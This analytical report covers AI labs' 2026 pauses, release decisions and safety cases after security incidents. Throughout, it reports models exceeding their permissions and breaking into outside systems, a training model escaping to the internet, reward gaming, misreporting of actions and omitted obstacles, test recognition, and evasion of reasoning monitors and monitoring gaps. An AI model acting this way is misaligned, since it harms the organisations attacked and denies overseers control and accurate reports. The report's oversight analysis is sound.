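| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in and early results for Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring, more evidence of alignment |
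| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Break-ins during security tests | Outside security tests, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training | Tests resumed by 31 August; most training resumed after several weeks | Automatic blocking, and rules for partners |
| OpenAI, disclosed 25 September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Training without internet access, and repairs to security flaws |

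Alignment here means the extent to which a model does what its developers and users want. OpenAI and Anthropic presented the first three holds as company decisions, without naming the people who ordered them.

OpenAI was clearer about who should stop work in an emergency. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm that alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Those who want to continue therefore bear the burden of proof, and staff on duty can stop the work without waiting for the chief executive.

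Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns in September but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Since he controls Meta, the delay probably needed his agreement.

### Restarting before the cause is clear

OpenAI's first hold, on a model that could work alone for long periods, ended before outsiders heard of it. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited access had resumed several weeks earlier.

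Before the restart, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that followed whole sessions and could pause them. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This was a fairly weak test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same failures. OpenAI partly compensated by keeping access limited and watching for new kinds of failure.

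Anthropic resumed outside security tests while it was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did. Its new rules for partners resemble launch commit criteria. Before every evaluation, partners should check that the test environment is sealed and the task is solvable, and tell the model what is off limits. They should also run a monitor that can end the evaluation.

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures. By 31 August, it also attributed them to two faults in the models, bias in judging whether a system was real and recklessness in pursuing their tasks.

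The restart was still defensible, because Anthropic believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents even with the same models. NASA reasoned similarly when it changed Orion's return path without waiting for a better heat shield. However, one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because that reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

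In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Each repaired environment had to be recertified before another training run could use it, a requirement similar to certification of flight readiness. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use.

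### GPT-6 Astra at the gate

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a coming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

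OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber risk.

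By 1 September the evidence was much clearer. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert assessments, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI therefore named Astra its first Critical model.

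OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Its Preparedness Framework allowed this if the safeguards were adequate. Only a small group of testers could initially use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the general version could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI thus accepted some false alarms to reduce the chance of missing a real attack.

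The framework required OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves much open to interpretation. In OpenAI's published tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses filters and stricter limits for risky accounts, so the overall protection is probably much better. But outsiders cannot tell from the refusal rate whether it is sufficient.

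OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the systems around them when given very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The announcement did not give the number of tests. If Astra made no attempts in 50 tests, its true rate could still be almost 6 percent at 95% confidence, while with 1,000 tests the upper limit would be 0.3 percent. Astra might also have avoided attacking because it recognised that it was being tested.

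Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated attacks without authorisation. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. OpenAI's tests and the institute's measured different things, so both findings could be accurate, but OpenAI's claim depends on which test is used. The institute's finding became public only in late September, after the release.

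In August OpenAI had acknowledged that its upcoming models needed an approach beyond the current framework, but it judged Astra under the 2025 version.

After Astra, a Critical rating no longer meant an unusual delay. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another Critical model, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to expand access within weeks. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classed as high severity. Finding such flaws is a benefit of release, and restricting access is a sensible way to get it. But once several models are above the highest threshold, the rating cannot show whether the next one is more dangerous than the last.

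### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got around the restrictions that should have kept it offline. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

If the alarm had the highest priority, OpenAI's 30-minute rule should have led to a pause within about 45 minutes of the start. The stop was slow even though OpenAI had a rule for stopping, but Mint does not give the alarm's priority, so the delay does not prove that staff broke the rule.

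OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It built training environments without internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That statement doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

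Finding new flaws also suggests that others remain. If two teams search the same system independently, their overlap gives a rough estimate of the total:

total flaws ≈ (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) / flaws found by both.

For example, suppose one team finds ten flaws and a second finds eight. If only two are the same, the estimated total is 40, of which the teams have found 16. If the second team's eight are all among the first team's ten, the estimated total is ten, and the teams have probably found nearly everything. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which usually makes the estimate too low. Still, a company could require the estimated number of remaining flaws to be within a set limit before restarting.

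On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a faster system for stopping work. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, even if the research team has not built its own shutdown mechanism. Control Room would have helped on 20 September if the two-and-a-half-hour delay was technical, but much less if staff spent most of that time deciding whether to stop.

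### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. This was not the model involved in the September incident. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had shelved Astra.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on two points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did not always stay within the scope of what it was allowed to do or tell users accurately what it had done. In some tests it acted without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. It had also done worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale.

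GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing hard tasks without help and less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. Jain said OpenAI had to balance this persistence against staying within limits. Both qualities affect what a model does when it is blocked, so training for one can easily weaken the other.

Neither criterion was one of the capability thresholds that had dominated the companies' frameworks. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and it apparently kept that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra.

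It is less clear who said no. Jain explained the decision publicly, but Rai and Mint attribute it only to the company. OpenAI's framework gave its leaders the final decision, but outsiders can't tell whether safety staff prevailed over leaders who wanted to launch or everyone agreed. If safety staff prevailed, that would be much better evidence that their objections influence launch decisions.

The model apparently never reached the public. OpenAI did not list GPT-6.1 Astra among its releases up to 4 November. The Greek news site Reporter (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain, reported that OpenAI would concentrate on the safety of later, more capable models. A company can still use a model internally after cancelling its release. Jain said the bar was particularly high for models released to users, which suggests a lower bar for models used only by employees.

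A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out late in the year. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

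OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its poor reporting to users, but put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale although that model's reporting had also got worse in one respect. The different decisions may be reasonable, because leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than misreporting an action, and GPT-6.2 Astra did not show the same general decline in alignment. But OpenAI has not published a limit, so nobody outside the company can check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

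The system card also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. It was the first model OpenAI had released at that level. thezvi credited the company with admitting this but doubted that its safeguards would be enough in the situations where they mattered most.

### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI published its proposal to use safety documents as a gate within training, a step towards full safety cases.

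A safety case is the same kind of structured argument as an assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it for a system in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe behind a public service's filters may not be safe in a training environment without them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

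An invented example shows how this might work for a training run. The developer claims that continuing the run for another week will not cause serious harm outside the company, and supports this with three smaller claims:

- The model cannot reach the internet.
- Monitors would quickly notice an attempt.
- Staff could stop the run before the attempt did serious damage.

For each claim, the developer supplies test results and lists the assumptions behind them. The run continues only if reviewers accept the whole argument.

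The incident of 20 September would have been a fair test of such a case. The first claim was false, because a configuration error had left a way out. The second held up reasonably well, since an alarm was raised after 15 minutes. The third was doubtful, because the run continued for more than two hours. An investigator could have used the document to see which part of the argument had failed, and the developer would have had to repair that part before training resumed.

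Under a capability threshold, a company may continue until someone shows that the model has crossed it, unless the rules treat doubt as a reason to stop. Under a safety case, the company must first give a convincing reason to continue, so the run stays on hold if reviewers find the evidence inconclusive.

Training changes the model, so evidence about last week's version may not apply to this week's, and the developer has to update its safety case as the run progresses. Frequent reviews take a lot of work, but the longer the developer waits between them, the more outdated the evidence becomes. The developer can reduce this problem by relying mainly on containment, which does not depend on how the model behaves, but a more capable model may be better at escaping.

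The company could also write a weak case and approve it itself. Thiokol and Marshall had a structured argument for accepting O-ring erosion, with calculations and laboratory tests, and reviewers approved it for years. A safety case therefore needs someone who looks for faults in the argument and can reject it.

By 18 November, the date of its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was introducing a safety-case process and asking for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. According to ITHome's summary of the document, OpenAI expected this to slow releases.

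### Commercial pressure

OpenAI had strong reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, where it had launched products in earlier years. Reuters reported that Anthropic, its main rival for programmers' business, had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. On 29 September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

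OpenAI still cancelled the release, which is evidence that companies do not always find a way to interpret their criteria in favour of launching. It had also delayed GPT-6 Astra and, by its own account, accepted "great cost and delays" to its research. The monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing those models use. If they used a third, the monitoring would use about 7 percent.

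The holds also lost time in a close race. The two-week pause in the summer and the 11 days in September add up to 25 days, more than a quarter of a three-month lead. The actual loss was smaller, because smaller-scale training continued in the summer and OpenAI used both pauses for work it would have had to do eventually.

However, the cancellation cost OpenAI only the extra revenue that an improved version would have brought, because GPT-6 Astra remained on sale. OpenAI also had a new model to offer developers on the day of the conference, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released on 29 September and advertised as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. NASA's decision to bring Starliner back empty was similarly made easier because another capsule could carry the astronauts.

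OpenAI also had some commercial reasons not to release the model. After a summer of break-ins, a widely used model that exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions could have driven away customers and investors. OpenAI's chief executive had also just joined calls for the industry to slow down. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if its only competitive model failed a safety test. A no-go decision is still useful when it also makes commercial sense, and companies will find it easier to make one if they keep an older model on sale and don't announce release dates too early.

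### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but they usually can't tell why a company withheld it or confirm that training stopped. Almost everything public about the length and scope of the holds comes from the companies themselves. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's training pause in September, after the company had disclosed it and restarted most of the work.

Outsiders also learned of some of the break-ins only because the companies told them. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had detected the activity. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

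The companies' disclosures were often against their own interests, which makes them more credible. Anthropic corrected its count of incidents and withdrew its earlier, milder explanation. After finding the fourth incident, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But Anthropic designed and ran that search itself, and its first search had missed something important.

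In an independent pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. By then training had been running again for three weeks.

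METR has a better chance to check Anthropic's account under its agreement with the company. For an initial eight weeks, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic says it will extend the review for as long as METR considers necessary.
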